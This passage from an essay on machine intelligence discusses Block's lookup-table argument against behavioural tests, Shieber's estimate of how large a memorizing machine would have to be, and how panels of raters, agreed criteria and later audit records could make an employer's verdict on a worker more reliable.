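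Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it, but he doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently.

A call-centre version of the machine would need to store every series of calls, messages and instructions that could arrive in a month, with a good response at each point. Suppose an operator promised a man a $40 refund before the company cut the refund limit to $20. When he rings back, the machine finds the entry that matches everything since the first day, including the promise and the new limit, and follows the response stored there, which is to pay him $40.

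The machine would also seem to learn, because the programmers would have written fewer mistakes into every entry that follows a supervisor's correction. A month-long trial couldn't distinguish it from an excellent operator, even if the trial measured improvement.

Nobody could build a machine that passes the Turing test by memorizing a reply for every possible conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine that can store *N* bits can therefore pass a test of at most about log₂(*N*) ÷ 16.7 seconds.

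| Machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in each Planck volume (an extremely tiny unit of space) | 36.6 seconds |
| Equally dense, but small enough for signals to cross it in time | About 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Even one ordinary call would be too long for the universe-sized machine, which could store only about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. If a caller says 200 words, and each word carries 5 bits, as Shieber assumes, the caller's side of the conversation could go 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, or about 10³⁰¹. For a month of 800 such calls, the number of entries would have more than 240,000 digits.

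A developer could shrink the table by giving similar calls the same reply, but the program would then have to recognise which calls are similar. "My dad's passed" and "the account holder has died" need the same reply, while "my dad's passed his driving test" needs a different one. The program becomes less like Block's machine as it gets better at telling such calls apart.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

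*The mind as computer*, a set of course notes, quotes Block as saying that his argument requires "only that the machine be logically possible, not that it be feasible", so Shieber's calculation doesn't refute it. Block is attacking the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly. If that were true, a machine with this ability would have to be intelligent in any universe, including an imaginary one with room for the table.

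But an employer is judging a worker that runs on real computers, and the calculation shows that such a worker can't be using a complete table. She doesn't need a definition of intelligence that holds in every imaginable universe. Shieber argues elsewhere that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions that critics say intelligence requires. So Block's argument succeeds against defining intelligence by an employer's verdict, but it is much weaker against using the verdict as evidence.

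Proudfoot avoids Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a stored table, by limiting her criterion to the actual world, since Turing wanted to build real machines. This limit is reasonable for a test, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that appearing intelligent makes a machine intelligent, because Block's machine would appear just as intelligent in a universe large enough to hold its table. The obvious reason to exclude the machine is that it produces its replies in the wrong way, which is Block's point.

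A worker can also be unintelligent without using a complete table. The payroll program, for example, needs very little storage because the same few things happen every month. The variety of the work therefore matters more than the length of the trial.

### What would improve the verdict

Using several judges helps because some of their mistakes cancel out. For example, two separate panels of *k* managers might each average their members' ratings and keep 70 per cent of workers. If single managers' ratings correlate at 0.65, the two panels' averages correlate at 0.65*k* ÷ (1 + 0.65(*k* − 1)).

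| Managers on each panel | Correlation between panels | Workers who get opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 12% |

These figures hold only if the managers' mistakes are unrelated. If all five managers rate a worker higher because it asks about their weekends, averaging their ratings won't remove the bias.

Agreeing on specific criteria beforehand could help with this. Jackson and colleagues' results suggest that headings such as "communication" often add little to a supervisor's general impression. Checking whether each invoice has the right amount, date and tax code depends less on whether the manager likes the worker. The managers should also examine the same sample of work, so that they don't disagree merely because they saw different work.

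Records of what happened later depend less on impressions. An auditor might find a year afterwards that a friendly bookkeeper had claimed the wrong tax relief, or that an abrupt one had made no mistakes. The tester should compare these records with those of people who kept similar accounts, because a worker with easy clients will make fewer mistakes.

With all these improvements, five managers might agree about every bookkeeper, and the auditor might confirm that they were right. The managers would then have an excellent measure of how well each one keeps books. Whether it also measured intelligence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The same managers could agree just as completely that the payroll program was worth keeping, and that alone wouldn't show it was intelligent. To learn whether a worker was intelligent,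 they would have to give it unfamiliar work and find out how it produced its answers. If Block is right, even flawless behaviour couldn't settle the question unless they knew what produced it.
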